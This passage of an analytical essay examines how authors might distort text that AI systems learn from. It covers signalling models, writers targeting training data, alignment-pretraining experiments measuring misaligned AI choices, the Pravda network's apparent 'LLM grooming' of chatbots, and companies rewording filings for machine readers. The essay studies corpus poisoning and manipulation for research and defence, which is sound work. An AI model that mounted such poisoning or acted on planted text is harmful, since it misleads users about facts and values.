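| 3 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

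The adjusting reader always does better than one that ignores the text, though its advantage shrinks towards zero as the stakes rise. The loss grows slowly because the reader gives the text less weight, which discourages authors from pushing. When the stakes rise from 1 to 10, the typical push only about triples, from 0.68 to 2. A reader that commits to a lower weight than the resulting text would justify can do somewhat better than the adjusting reader.

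The adjusting reader may also have difficulty reaching its resting point. Suppose that in each round it adopts the weight that would have been best for the previous round's text, and authors respond at once. With stakes of 1, the weight starts at 1, moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. With stakes above 2, it never settles. At stakes of 3, it eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, authors distort the text, so the reader lowers the weight. Authors then write more naturally, and the reader raises it again. The reader's error alternates between 5.2 and 0.76, both worse than the 0.60 at the resting point. A developer that retrained a system on each year's writing could have this problem unless it changed the weight gradually or worked out the authors' response in advance.

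### Who pushes, and what the reader wants to know

Most real corpora will probably have both kinds of push. If authors lean the same way on average, the reader can subtract that average, and only the differences between authors damage the evidence. How much damage they do depends partly on whether the people who push hardest also care most. At stakes of 1, the adjusting reader's error is 0.32 when $v$ and $g$ are unrelated. It falls to 0.15 if their correlation is 0.5, because a strong statement then suggests strong concern both directly and through the push. If the correlation is −0.5, the error rises to 0.53. Frankel and Kartik think the correlation could be positive in school testing, since well-prepared pupils often also have more help with studying to the test. They expect it to be negative in online shopping, where sellers who buy fake reviews may also skimp on the quality of their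 products.

The effort someone puts into influencing an AI might itself be useful evidence. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal needs to estimate how strongly people feel, and someone may try harder to influence it because she feels strongly. But she may also do so because she writes easily and has time to spare. In Frankel and Kartik's model, higher stakes and greater ease of distortion have the same effect on what an author writes, so a reader cannot tell from her text alone which one was responsible.

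A reader that wants only the average of many people's values is in a much better position. At stakes of 3, individual pushes are typically about 1.2, but the average push across 10,000 independent authors is within roughly 0.01 of its expected value. The reader can subtract that expected value to get a very accurate average of people's values, but only if it knows the expected value. If it misjudges the average inclination to push by 0.1, its answer will be wrong by 0.12 however many authors it reads. CEV also requires more than an average, because the AI has to distinguish people who feel strongly from people who write as if they did.

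### When words cost nothing

In all these models, distorting a text has some downside for its author. But many statements about values take no more effort to make when they are false, such as "I care deeply about my privacy." Economists call this cheap talk. The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which one person knows something and sends a message about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

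Suppose an author's concern for privacy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants the reader to place it 0.1 above its true value. If the reader knows this and subtracts 0.1, she will add 0.2, and if the reader subtracts 0.2, she will add 0.3. If distortion carries a penalty, she stops at a point the reader can calculate. Without one, she has no reason to stop before the top of the scale, so the reader can neither trust an exact statement nor correct it.

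Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer statements can still be informative. In this example, the author can credibly say whether her concern is "low", between 0 and 0.3, or "high", between 0.3 and 1. The reader takes the middle of the range as an estimate, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An author at exactly 0.3 wants the reader to place her at 0.4, and both estimates miss that by 0.25, so either word suits her equally. Authors below 0.3 prefer the estimate of 0.15 and authors above 0.3 prefer 0.65, so none of them has a reason to lie.

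The number of possible ranges depends on the gap between what the author and the reader want. Lecture slides from Columbia University include a derivation, for a similar example, of the condition that fixes the boundaries. Under this condition, neighbouring ranges differ in length by four times that gap. For a scale from 0 to 1, this gives the following results when the author uses as many ranges as she can.

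| Gap between author's and reader's wishes | Ranges | Share of the original uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

If there is only one range, either every author writes the same thing or what each author writes is unrelated to her values. Even a gap of 0.01 reduces a continuous scale to seven ranges. The ranges are also narrower at the end of the scale that the author would rather avoid. When someone with a reason to sound concerned says that her concern is low, the reader can place it within a range 0.3 wide, but if she says it is high, the range is 0.7 wide.

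These are the best cases. The author and the reader could also settle into a pattern in which she writes at random and it ignores her. Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, the best case becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when both parties want the same thing, and talk is useless when one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most authors are between these extremes, because they want the AI to understand them but also to favour them a little.

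Writing about values is rarely pure cheap talk, in which lying takes no effort. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, as the two ends of a continuum. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied messages that combine cheap talk with a second channel that is harder to falsify. A diary works in much the same way. Its author can easily claim to value privacy, but inventing an account of how she changed the locks and argued with the locksmith over the bill takes more work. As the difficulty of falsifying the second channel shrinks, Kartik's model comes arbitrarily close to cheap talk. If a language model invented such accounts for her, her diary would also move closer to cheap talk.

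### What the calculation takes for granted

The adjusting reader's results depend mainly on its knowing authors' average inclination to push, how much that inclination varies, and how it relates to their values. A lender can learn such things from experience because it eventually finds out which borrowers repay. A reader of values may never observe anyone's true values, so it has nothing comparable to check its estimates against. The text may not reveal how authors push either. At stakes of 1, the adjusting reader's authors produce text with a variance of about 1.46. The variance would be the same if every author simply exaggerated by 21%, yet the reader could then recover everyone's values perfectly. A reader that does not know how authors push would therefore do worse than these figures suggest.

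The formula applies only if authors know the reader's weight and respond to it exactly as described. People trying to influence an AI system will usually have only a rough idea of how it works. Their mistaken guesses would add another source of variation to the push, although many might not bother trying because they know so little.

Frankel and Kartik restrict the reader to straight-line rules. If $v$ and $g$ are normally distributed, no more complicated rule would work better for the adjusting reader, but for other distributions one might. The model also puts no upper limit on the authors' scale. With a limit, as Frankel and Kartik note for school tests, information can be lost even if everyone has the same inclination to push.

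The model also doesn't cover a long relationship in which authors consider how today's text will affect tomorrow's reading. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) studied an investor who watches a noisy measure of performance, which the other party can secretly manipulate, and decides when to pull out. As both become extremely patient, the measure stops giving the investor useful information. This result is more pessimistic than the one for the adjusting reader, where some evidence always remains. It applies more readily to a company or campaign that expects to publish for decades than to a diarist, who seldom plans her entries around what a machine will conclude in ten years.

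### Values with many dimensions

The calculation uses one number for each text, but people value many things and write about them in many ways, which gives writers more features to manipulate. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, they change each feature of their data in proportion to its weight, and change it less if it is hard to alter. The resulting biases add up across features, but the statistician can still correct for them, knowing how hard each feature is to alter. Frankel and Kartik suggest that when some features are harder to manipulate than others, the reader should rely relatively more on the harder ones.

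Readers can also separate an author's values from her push more easily when she writes about several subjects. Suppose her push has the same variance as her values. From a text on one subject, the best estimate leaves half of the original uncertainty about what she values. If she writes about 25 unrelated subjects and pushes equally on all of them, only about 4% remains for each. Differences in how much she cares about each subject roughly cancel in the average, but her push remains. For example, someone who complains strongly about noise, queues, her neighbour's hedge and the new bus timetable probably exaggerates, and the reader can allow for this when she writes about privacy.

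This works only if the reader can predict how much she exaggerates on one subject from how much she exaggerates on others. If the amounts are unrelated, the reader learns no more about her concern for privacy from 25 subjects than from one, and half of the uncertainty remains. Authors who understand the reading rule also have a reason to make the amounts unrelated, because once the reader subtracts general exaggeration, an author can gain only by exaggerating more on some subjects than on others.

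The mathematics also becomes harder with many dimensions, because the calculation relies on straight-line responses by authors and a straight-line rule for the reader, and these are not automatically compatible. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) investigates the conditions under which they are, using the example of sensors in an electricity grid that send strategic reports to a controller. The sensors' designer would have given them their goals, but a reader of human values has to infer an author's goals separately for each subject. That inference will be hardest when an author writes naturally about everything except the one question whose answer she wants to influence, as a fishing company might do with quotas.

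## Do authors already write to shape what AI systems learn?

Economists who model manipulation assume that authors want to influence the reader, and a few real authors say they do. In *Comment*, a Bloomberg column from January 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI systems as well as about them. He recommended the same to anyone who had ever posted on social media and to people who speak at business meetings where an AI takes notes.

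Cowen's argument owes a lot to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argued that people who don't write are erasing their values and preferences from the future, by which he meant from language models. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, quoted from these remarks in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), five months before his column. Dan Kagan-Kans, who surveyed the idea in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, traced all serious discussion of it back to Gwern. Cowen and Gwern, the two best-known advocates, are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

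Nobody has measured how common strategic writing is. Kagan-Kans wrote that there "aren't many" people writing for AI so far, but gave no count. Counting them would mean comparing what authors wrote with what they would have written if they hadn't been aware of AI readers, and the authors may not know the difference. Kagan-Kans noticed that the thought of AI readers made him work more urgently and sometimes choose subjects that would stay relevant longer, but he also wondered whether the real cause was his new baby.

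### What these authors want

Some authors mainly want to inform. Gwern publishes source code with extensive notes so that models will become more useful to him, a goal that has little to do with what anyone concludes about values. His essay *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* recommends recording things that a model could not find elsewhere. His ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, written in an African language that hardly exists online. The farmer describes which materials he rejected, what broke, and how the neighbours who had gossiped about him came to help him finish it. A reader could learn a good deal from this about what the farmer and his neighbours care about, and all of it could be true. But Gwern also advises people to write about their preferences, particularly those that would surprise others. A reader that treated the results as a fair sample would overestimate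 how common unusual tastes are.

Other authors want to persuade AI systems. Cowen notes that people increasingly put their questions to language models, so even a slight shift in a model's views would reach everyone who asks. Chakrabarti (2025) published an open letter, based on one that James Miller and others wrote in 2023, asking future AIs to spare humanity. He hoped it would end up in training data but admitted this was probably quixotic. The letter appeals mainly to the AI's own interests. For example, aliens might distrust an AI that had destroyed its makers, or the AI might be in a simulation designed to test it. Hardly anybody wants to stay alive for these reasons. A naive reader would correctly conclude that the letter's authors want humanity to survive, but could be quite wrong about why.

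In 2026 two groups concerned with animals and AI offered $5,000 in prizes for essays and stories in which AI systems protect non-human beings. Entrants type a prompt, and a language model writes the piece. The organisers score it partly by how strongly it activates something like the concept of compassion inside another model, and they openly plan to offer the collection to AI developers as training material. Most entrants probably do care about animals, so a system inferring values from the collection would be right about the direction of theirs. It would have more trouble judging how strongly they care, because an entry takes only about thirty seconds, which is weaker evidence than a week spent writing a story.

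A third motive is to be remembered. Cowen thinks that writing for AI is most people's best chance of intellectual immortality, and advises them to record what upsets them and "what you really treasure". In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* from August 2024, Gwern Branwen said that future systems will be able to recover a person's stable traits from almost any large body of their writing, but that what they felt on a particular day or thought of a particular film will be lost unless they wrote it down. People who write to be remembered have a reason to be accurate, since a misleading record wouldn't preserve who they were.

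It also gives people a reason to write as a better version of themselves. Gwern suggested in the same interview that people can write "for the persona you would like to become". His cautionary example is the journalist Kevin Roose, who published a strange conversation with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot. According to Gwern, later models treated Roose as a liar who invades people's privacy because they had learned about the episode. This is an anecdote, but people who believe it have a reason to be careful about how they appear in text.

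Cowen also recommends being nice to AI systems in case they favour people who favour them. He calls this conjecture. If many people followed the advice, a reader who took their writing at face value would overestimate how fond humans are of AI.

Finally, some people want to misrepresent the facts or their own views. None of these writers recommends that, and Gwern advises against contrived text, which he believes models recognise. Companies already word some of their filings for machine readers. The organisations researchers most often accuse of trying to deceive chatbots are state propagandists.

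### Values that would otherwise go unwritten

Authors who know that AI systems will read their work can also add evidence about human values. Gwern said in the interview that he now tries to write more about his preferences, desires and judgments, because an AI could not replace them even in principle. He said "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you", so it cannot decide which flavour he likes. Most people never write such things down, because no human reader would be interested. An author who does so because an AI might be interested is aware of her AI readers, but her push is zero as long as she describes her preferences accurately.

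This extra text can be useful even if some of it is dishonest. Suppose half of a population dislikes music in shops. Without awareness, 1% of the people who dislike it write complaints, and 0.1% of the others write something similar. The likelihood ratio is ten, but hardly anyone has written anything. Now suppose awareness raises these rates to 20% and 4%. The ratio falls to five, so each complaint is weaker evidence. But a reader estimating who dislikes the music could reduce its mean squared error by about 6% using the second set of texts, compared with only about 0.4% using the first.

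The gain depends on who starts writing. It is largest on subjects that nobody has much reason to lie about, such as shop music and ice cream, and it could easily become a loss on subjects such as fishing quotas.

Some people write less when they learn that machines are reading. Gwern complains that risk-averse people are "opting-out and going dark", and Kagan-Kans concludes that anyone who wants future AIs to forget her must not write at all. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 writers care strongly about privacy, and that half of those 400 stop publishing for this reason. Privacy-minded writers then make up 200 of the remaining 800, or 25% instead of 40%. Checking the remaining texts for exaggeration would not reveal the error, because every one of them may be natural.

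### A drop in the ocean

In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander doubts that essays have much effect on what an AI believes, mainly because alignment training will outweigh the corpus. If he published a good argument for atheism, for example, developers would still train their models to be neutral about religion. Even without that training, he argues, his essay would barely affect an AI that took a weighted average of its corpus, which includes millennia of writing about God. An AI that thought the question through for itself would soon get beyond anything the essay could teach it. The essay would matter only to an AI that was impressed by good writing and still needed it, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that.

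The alignment pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues allow a rough test of the first half. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, the researchers had language models write about 2,800 documents, from research papers to film summaries, in which an AI faced a similar situation, behaved well and explained why it had rejected the alternative. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% in the model trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents alongside 550 billion tokens of ordinary text.

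That fall is much bigger than averaging would produce. Mixing 1% of examples of perfect behavior into a corpus that otherwise yields 45% would give about 44.6%. Even if the model averaged only over text about AI, the result would be about 41%, because the researchers' filter for such text caught about 9% of the corpus, which makes the added documents roughly a tenth of the training text on that subject. Documents that closely match a question seem to have far more effect than their share of the corpus would suggest. The match can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rate fell almost as far on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

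None of this helps someone who writes a single essay. An essay of 1,500 words is about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers added the equivalent of 2.75 million essays. Alexander mentions what he calls the "Silverbook strategy" of publishing 5,000 related novels. At 75,000 words each, the novels would total about 500 million tokens, the same amount of good examples that Tice and colleagues used in another test. In that test, they trained a finished model on the examples in a short extra stage, mixed with an equal amount of earlier text. After alignment training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about eleven times as many good examples throughout.

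Much of the effect came from the timing, which the researchers controlled. The same 500 million tokens would have made up less than 0.1% of the whole corpus if they had been scattered through it. An outside author cannot decide whether or when a developer uses her text, but she can give it to the developer. Tice and colleagues thank Aaron Silverbook and his team at Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories used in some of their experiments. The organisers of the animal-welfare prize hope to supply text to developers in the same way.

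An author also can't be sure whether her writing will make a model better or worse. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model slightly worse at first, but after alignment training, the model that had read them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to remove. The result may also depend on when in training the model reads the text, and the researchers could not afford to repeat their training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. OpenAI's weaker results give a campaigner another reason not to count on a large effect. The experiments also measured how a model behaves, not what it learns about people.

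The second half of Alexander's dilemma applies to arguments more than to testimony. A superintelligent AI might not need help with the case for atheism. But thinking harder would not tell it whether a particular woman minds her sister reading her letters, and her diary may be the best evidence there is. The diary would still count for very little if the AI wants to know what people in general value, as it should, because she is one person among billions. The dilemma is therefore a good reason not to write persuasive essays, but a much weaker reason not to keep an honest record.

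Kagan-Kans thinks a lot depends on whether ideas in today's corpus gain influence as later models learn from the output of earlier ones, or lose it as models rely less on human text. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher he interviewed, expects that any influence in the second case would be "rather uninspiring". No experiment has followed an author's ideas through many generations of models, so this remains guesswork.

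### The Pravda network

The best-documented possible attempt to reach AI systems by mass publication concerns facts rather than values. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people. Its researchers named the practice "LLM grooming", but in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they claimed only a "potential intent". The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 daily visitors, which fits the researchers' suspicion.

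In March 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's breakdown, the chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in the rest.

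Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed both the figure and the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting some answers as repeating a false claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, so the two sides may disagree about how to classify some answers. Outsiders can't settle that without the unpublished material.

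The most informative result is where the citations occurred. Alyukov and colleagues asked three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's own questions | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

They concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argued that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have turned up in answers to all three kinds of question.

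That is good evidence that chatbots haven't been generally corrupted, but it doesn't show that the publishing had no effect. A chatbot can find a Pravda story in a data void only because somebody published it. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier findings that hostile states may deliberately target such voids, so grooming and gaps in coverage could both be part of the explanation. Alyukov and colleagues think deliberate targeting is unlikely in this case, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. They also acknowledge that their sample is small and their questions are narrow.

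The two studies also don't show that the network changed what any model had learned. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, so they could link to a page without having trained on it. The network's content could still reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources, and developers train models on Wikipedia.

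A system that infers values from a corpus would also have data voids. If only six people have written about whether a harbour should allow night fishing, a dozen planted posts would outnumber them. The posts might do damage even if the system didn't endorse them. When chatbots cited Pravda sites without endorsing the false claim, about a third of the answers presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports. A system that treated the planted posts the same way would present broad agreement about the harbour as a controversy.

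### A motive to fight over the corpus

Gwern describes writing as a vote on the future of AI, cast in "tokens it has to predict". Kagan-Kans also compares writing to voting, since people vote without expecting to decide the result. But unlike a voter, who gets one vote, an author can contribute as many tokens as she can produce.

This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky required that it not give people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. If a developer built one group's values into the design, every other group would have a reason to seize or sabotage the project. If the AI extrapolates everybody's wishes in the same way, each group can expect its wishes to count, and people confident in their beliefs can hope that better-informed humans would come to agree with them. But this removes the motive to fight only if nobody can deliberately increase the weight their own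 wishes receive.

A measure based on the volume of text would restore the motive. Suppose two equally large camps want opposite policies, and the AI settles on a compromise that reflects each camp's share of the text. Getting its way completely would be worth 100 units of effort to either camp. Each will then put in 25 units, because at that level one more unit of writing would move the compromise by about one percentage point, which is worth about one unit. The result is an even split, the same as if both had written equally little, but the two camps have used up 50 units between them. If either camp stopped alone, the other would have all the text and get its way completely. If one camp can write the same amount with half the effort, perhaps because it has a better language model, it will end up with two-thirds of the text and two-thirds of the weight in the compromise.

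Under CEV, the AI would use writing only as evidence of what each person wants, so 5,000 novels by one author would still be evidence about one author. This removes the reward for writing more, provided the AI can tell who wrote what. But authors could still gain influence by sounding intense, since CEV takes strength of feeling into account. A version of CEV that relied on text would therefore give authors some motive to write for the AI, even if the AI read carefully. Only an AI that could assess people directly, rather than through their writing, would remove that motive completely.

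People might also fight over what goes into the corpus. Alexander met someone with good connections at major AI companies who planned to train AIs on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. After Alexander argued against the plan for half an hour, the man offered to let him recommend books, but Alexander couldn't think of any. Other people would have had a list ready, and one of a few hundred chosen books counts for far more than one more post among billions.

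Alexander can imagine an AI that polls simulated humans, living and dead, on questions its own values leave open. He was uneasy partly because the AI would already need values that led it to hold the poll and determined whom to include. Text that shaped those values in pretraining would be part of the starting design, which Yudkowsky wanted nobody to fight over.

Such a fight could start over animals. CEV, as Arbital defines it, extrapolates the wishes of currently existing humans, so a pig's interests would count only as far as those humans turned out to care about pigs. Someone who thinks pigs matter in their own right therefore has a reason to give developers, before the extrapolation begins, stories in which AI systems protect pigs, and a meat producer has the same reason to pay for different stories.

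## What happened to texts that machines already score?

No government or AI developer has yet officially used a corpus to measure human values, so evidence on how authors respond has to come from texts that machines score for other reasons. The best-studied are the annual and quarterly reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many investors run programs that score the wording of these reports and trade on the result, and managers know this. Luke Ellis, chief executive of Man Group, an investment company that uses AI to manage some of its clients' money, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up on and that could lower the company's share price.

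*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies whether companies in general adapt their writing this way.

### Counting the machine readers

The SEC logged requests to download company reports, which show only roughly who reads them. In the working paper that became their article, Cao and colleagues counted a download as a machine's if it came from an internet address that downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day, or from a web crawler identified in the log. By this count, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

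A program can download a report without analysing it, so these figures are an upper limit on machine reading. But five of the ten heaviest downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, and such funds probably analyse what they download.

To estimate how many machine readers a company could expect, Cao and colleagues averaged the machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. They took the logarithm of that average, and an increase of one standard deviation on this scale means almost six times as many downloads. They also used two measures that don't depend on downloads. One is the share of the company's stock held by investment firms that have advertised AI jobs. The other is how common information technology degrees are in the states where its investors are headquartered, which the company's writing style could hardly affect.

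Companies that expected more machine readers produced reports that were easier for programs to process, for example, with tables that were easier to tell apart from the text. A sixfold increase in machine downloads was associated with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in machine readability. Other downloads made no difference. Clearly labelled tables don't mislead readers, so this part of the response to machine readers probably made the reports better evidence.

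### A published list of negative words

Researchers used to measure the tone of financial texts by counting negative words from a general psychological dictionary compiled at Harvard. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability*, found that almost three-quarters of the words this dictionary counted as negative in annual reports are not usually negative in finance. "Liability" is one of them, since every company has liabilities. They published a list of negative words for financial texts, which became the leading list for both researchers and trading programs. Anyone drafting a report could now look up which words would worsen its score.

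Cao and colleagues compared reports from before the list's publication (2004–2010) with reports from after it (2012–2016). They checked whether use of the newly listed words changed more at companies with many machine readers than at companies with few, then did the same for the Harvard words, which had been available since 1996. If the companies with many machine readers had simply been having better years, both sets of words should have become rarer in their reports.

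Use fell only for the newly listed words, which make up about 16 of every thousand words in the average report. After 2011, a company with six times as many machine downloads as another used about one fewer of them per thousand words than the earlier pattern predicted, a fall of 5% or slightly more. Use of the Harvard words did not fall, and in the stricter of two analyses it rose by about half a word per thousand. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a shift away from the listed words relative to possible close synonyms found only in the Harvard dictionary. One sentence in the working paper reverses the direction of this substitution, but the paper's results contradict that sentence.

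Of the words that are negative only on the newer list, "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "late" and "alleged" were among those whose use fell most in percentage terms. Each became between 10% and 35% less common. Some of this may be because companies had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded. But the main result held when Cao and colleagues accounted for restated accounts, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. Loughran and McDonald had also put a draft of their paper online in 2009, so some companies may have started to adapt early, which would make the difference between the two periods look smaller than it was.

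The change is modest, given that anyone could look up the rule. The middle half of all reports contain between 12 and 20 listed words per thousand, so a difference of one word per thousand seldom turns a gloomy report into a cheerful one. Differences in machine readership after 2011 explain only about 2% of the variation between reports. The total push could be larger, because a comparison between companies misses any change that all of them made equally and any differences in push that are unrelated to machine readership. The equal change would do little harm to an investor comparing companies, but the unrelated differences would do as much damage as in the model of differing push.

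### Which companies changed most

Companies presumably avoid the listed words more when they have more to gain from a good impression, and less when they have more to lose from a misleading one. Cao and colleagues tested this by looking separately at the companies about to raise the most outside finance and at those in the industries most exposed to lawsuits. The table shows how much use of the listed words fell, relative to the Harvard words, for a company with six times as many machine downloads.

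| Companies | Fall after 2011, per thousand words |
|---|---|
| Greatest need for outside finance | 1.8 |
| All others | 1.3 |
| Greatest risk of lawsuits | 1.0 |
| All others | 1.6 |

Both differences are in the expected direction, but the evidence is stronger for lawsuits (one-sided p = 0.03) than for finance (one-sided p = 0.07). The lawsuit result suggests that legal liability restrains writers even when changing a word takes no effort.

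Loughran and McDonald also listed words that relate to litigation, express uncertainty, or sound too hesitant or too sure, such as "possibly" and "must". After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on all of these too. This should worry anyone who infers values from text, because such words are often the best clue to how strongly someone holds an opinion. If writers remove both "possibly" and "must", it becomes harder to tell who is doubtful and who is certain.

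### Sentences and voices

A writer can evade a word list by using a synonym, but this is less likely to work on a program that analyzes the whole sentence. Google released such a program, the language model BERT, in 2018. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial texts to count negative sentences in annual reports. They found that after BERT's release, companies whose investors were better equipped with AI reduced their share of negative sentences relative to other companies.

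This is weaker evidence than the word-list test. Their measures of investors' AI capacity stopped in 2019 and they left out 2018, so the "after" period is a single year. They also had no rival measure, like the Harvard dictionary in the word-list test, that should have stayed the same if companies were responding to BERT. Companies with technically sophisticated investors might have done well in 2019 for other reasons, although the analysis allowed for differences in size, profitability, growth and share returns.

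Cao and colleagues also studied managers' voices. Investors can buy or download software that rates how positive and how excited a speaker sounds, and some managers reportedly train to score better. In about 43,000 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, managers whose companies had six times as many machine downloads sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The difference barely changed when the researchers controlled for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts. But they had no before-and-after test for voices and could not tell which investors were analysing the recordings. Managers at companies that attract quantitative funds may simply be better public speakers.

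### Less negative or less informative?

A report can contain fewer negative words without becoming worse evidence, as long as the remaining ones still indicate bad news. Cao and colleagues mention in a footnote that the listed words predicted share returns less well after 2011. They think this could be a sign of cheap talk, but note that published trading signals often lose their predictive power anyway. Suppose that "restatement" always means trouble. Once every fund has a program that looks for it, the share price will fall as soon as a report containing it appears. The word will then no longer predict later returns, even though it still always means trouble.

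Researchers need outcomes other than share prices to separate these explanations. In *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) also looked at companies' later earnings and at accounting fraud. They first measured how strongly each listed word expressed a negative or positive sentiment in a given year. Their method represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. A negative word scores highly if it resembles the other negative words much more than it resembles the positive ones.

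From 1997 to 2018, the listed negative words weakened in annual reports relative to the same words in financial news. They also weakened relative to managers' answers on earnings calls, for which the data began in 2003, while the positive words did not weaken. This is what one would expect if managers wrote reports strategically, because they can revise a report at leisure but have to answer analysts' questions on the spot, and journalists have less reason to protect a share price.

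It is harder to say how much of the weakening the word list caused. Zheng and colleagues found that negative words in annual reports were relatively weaker after 2011 than before. They found much the same when they compared the years before and after 2002, when a new law required companies to disclose risks and weaknesses. Neither comparison separated a sudden change from a trend, so a steady decline throughout the period would produce both results.

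Loughran and McDonald had linked their word lists to fraud and returns in reports from 1994 to 2008, but the lower-scoring words had since lost most of their use as evidence. In the section of the annual report where managers discuss the company's results, only the high-scoring negative words were reliably related to what happened next. When the share of these words was one standard deviation higher, the odds of accounting fraud were about 20% higher, future earnings were lower by about 5% of a standard deviation, and the share return in response to the report was 0.16 percentage points lower. An investor who still counted every listed word equally would therefore mix good evidence with words that were no longer much use.

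Zheng and colleagues recalculated the strength of each word every year, so their method resembles an adjusting reader. Their results suggest that such a reader can recover much of what a fixed list misses. But companies had no reason to write for this method when they prepared those reports. If investors adopted it, managers could start changing the context of negative words as well as the words themselves.

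Companies may already be pairing negative words with positive ones for reasons other than machine scoring. The share of sentences containing both roughly doubled between 1997 and 2018. An invented example is "Despite the closure of two plants, we achieved excellent growth." A word-counting program still finds "closure", but the rest of the sentence makes it sound less serious.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the overall share of negative words in annual reports rose by 85% over the same period, which they attribute to companies' growing fear of lawsuits. This is compatible with the findings of Cao and colleagues, who compared companies that have many machine readers with companies that have few, while Zheng and colleagues followed all companies over two decades. Reports in general can become more negative while the companies with many machine readers resist the trend. Zheng and colleagues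 also included risk sections in their analysis, which only about half of the reports had. If these sections became more common over the years, the share of negative words would have risen even if managers had not changed how they wrote.

Other evidence suggests that company texts still contain useful information, though it isn't always easy to find. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise reports and earnings calls. The summaries explained share-price reactions better than the originals did, and companies with more padding in their disclosures had less efficient share prices. This shows that the summaries were closer to what investors had responded to, but not that they were more accurate about the companies.

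Reports that become more informative to machines may leave readers without such tools at a greater disadvantage. Cao and colleagues found that when machines downloaded a report six times as often, the first trade that would prove profitable within 15 minutes came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. After such reports came out, there was also a larger increase in the gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and sell the shares. Traders usually widen that gap when they fear that someone else knows more than they do.

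### When a machine also does the writing

Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have been able to use a language model to draft text that other models will read. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, by a co-author of the research it describes, reports on more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of American companies' reports from 2019 to 2024. The number of sentences that appeared to be AI-generated rose by 38% after the launch. Sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but more alike and less specific to the company. Investors traded less on these sections, and share prices took longer to reflect their contents.

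This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If a model turns two companies' different worries into the same fluent paragraph, both companies are about equally likely to produce that paragraph, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. The same could happen in values research if people let a model polish their accounts of what matters to them.

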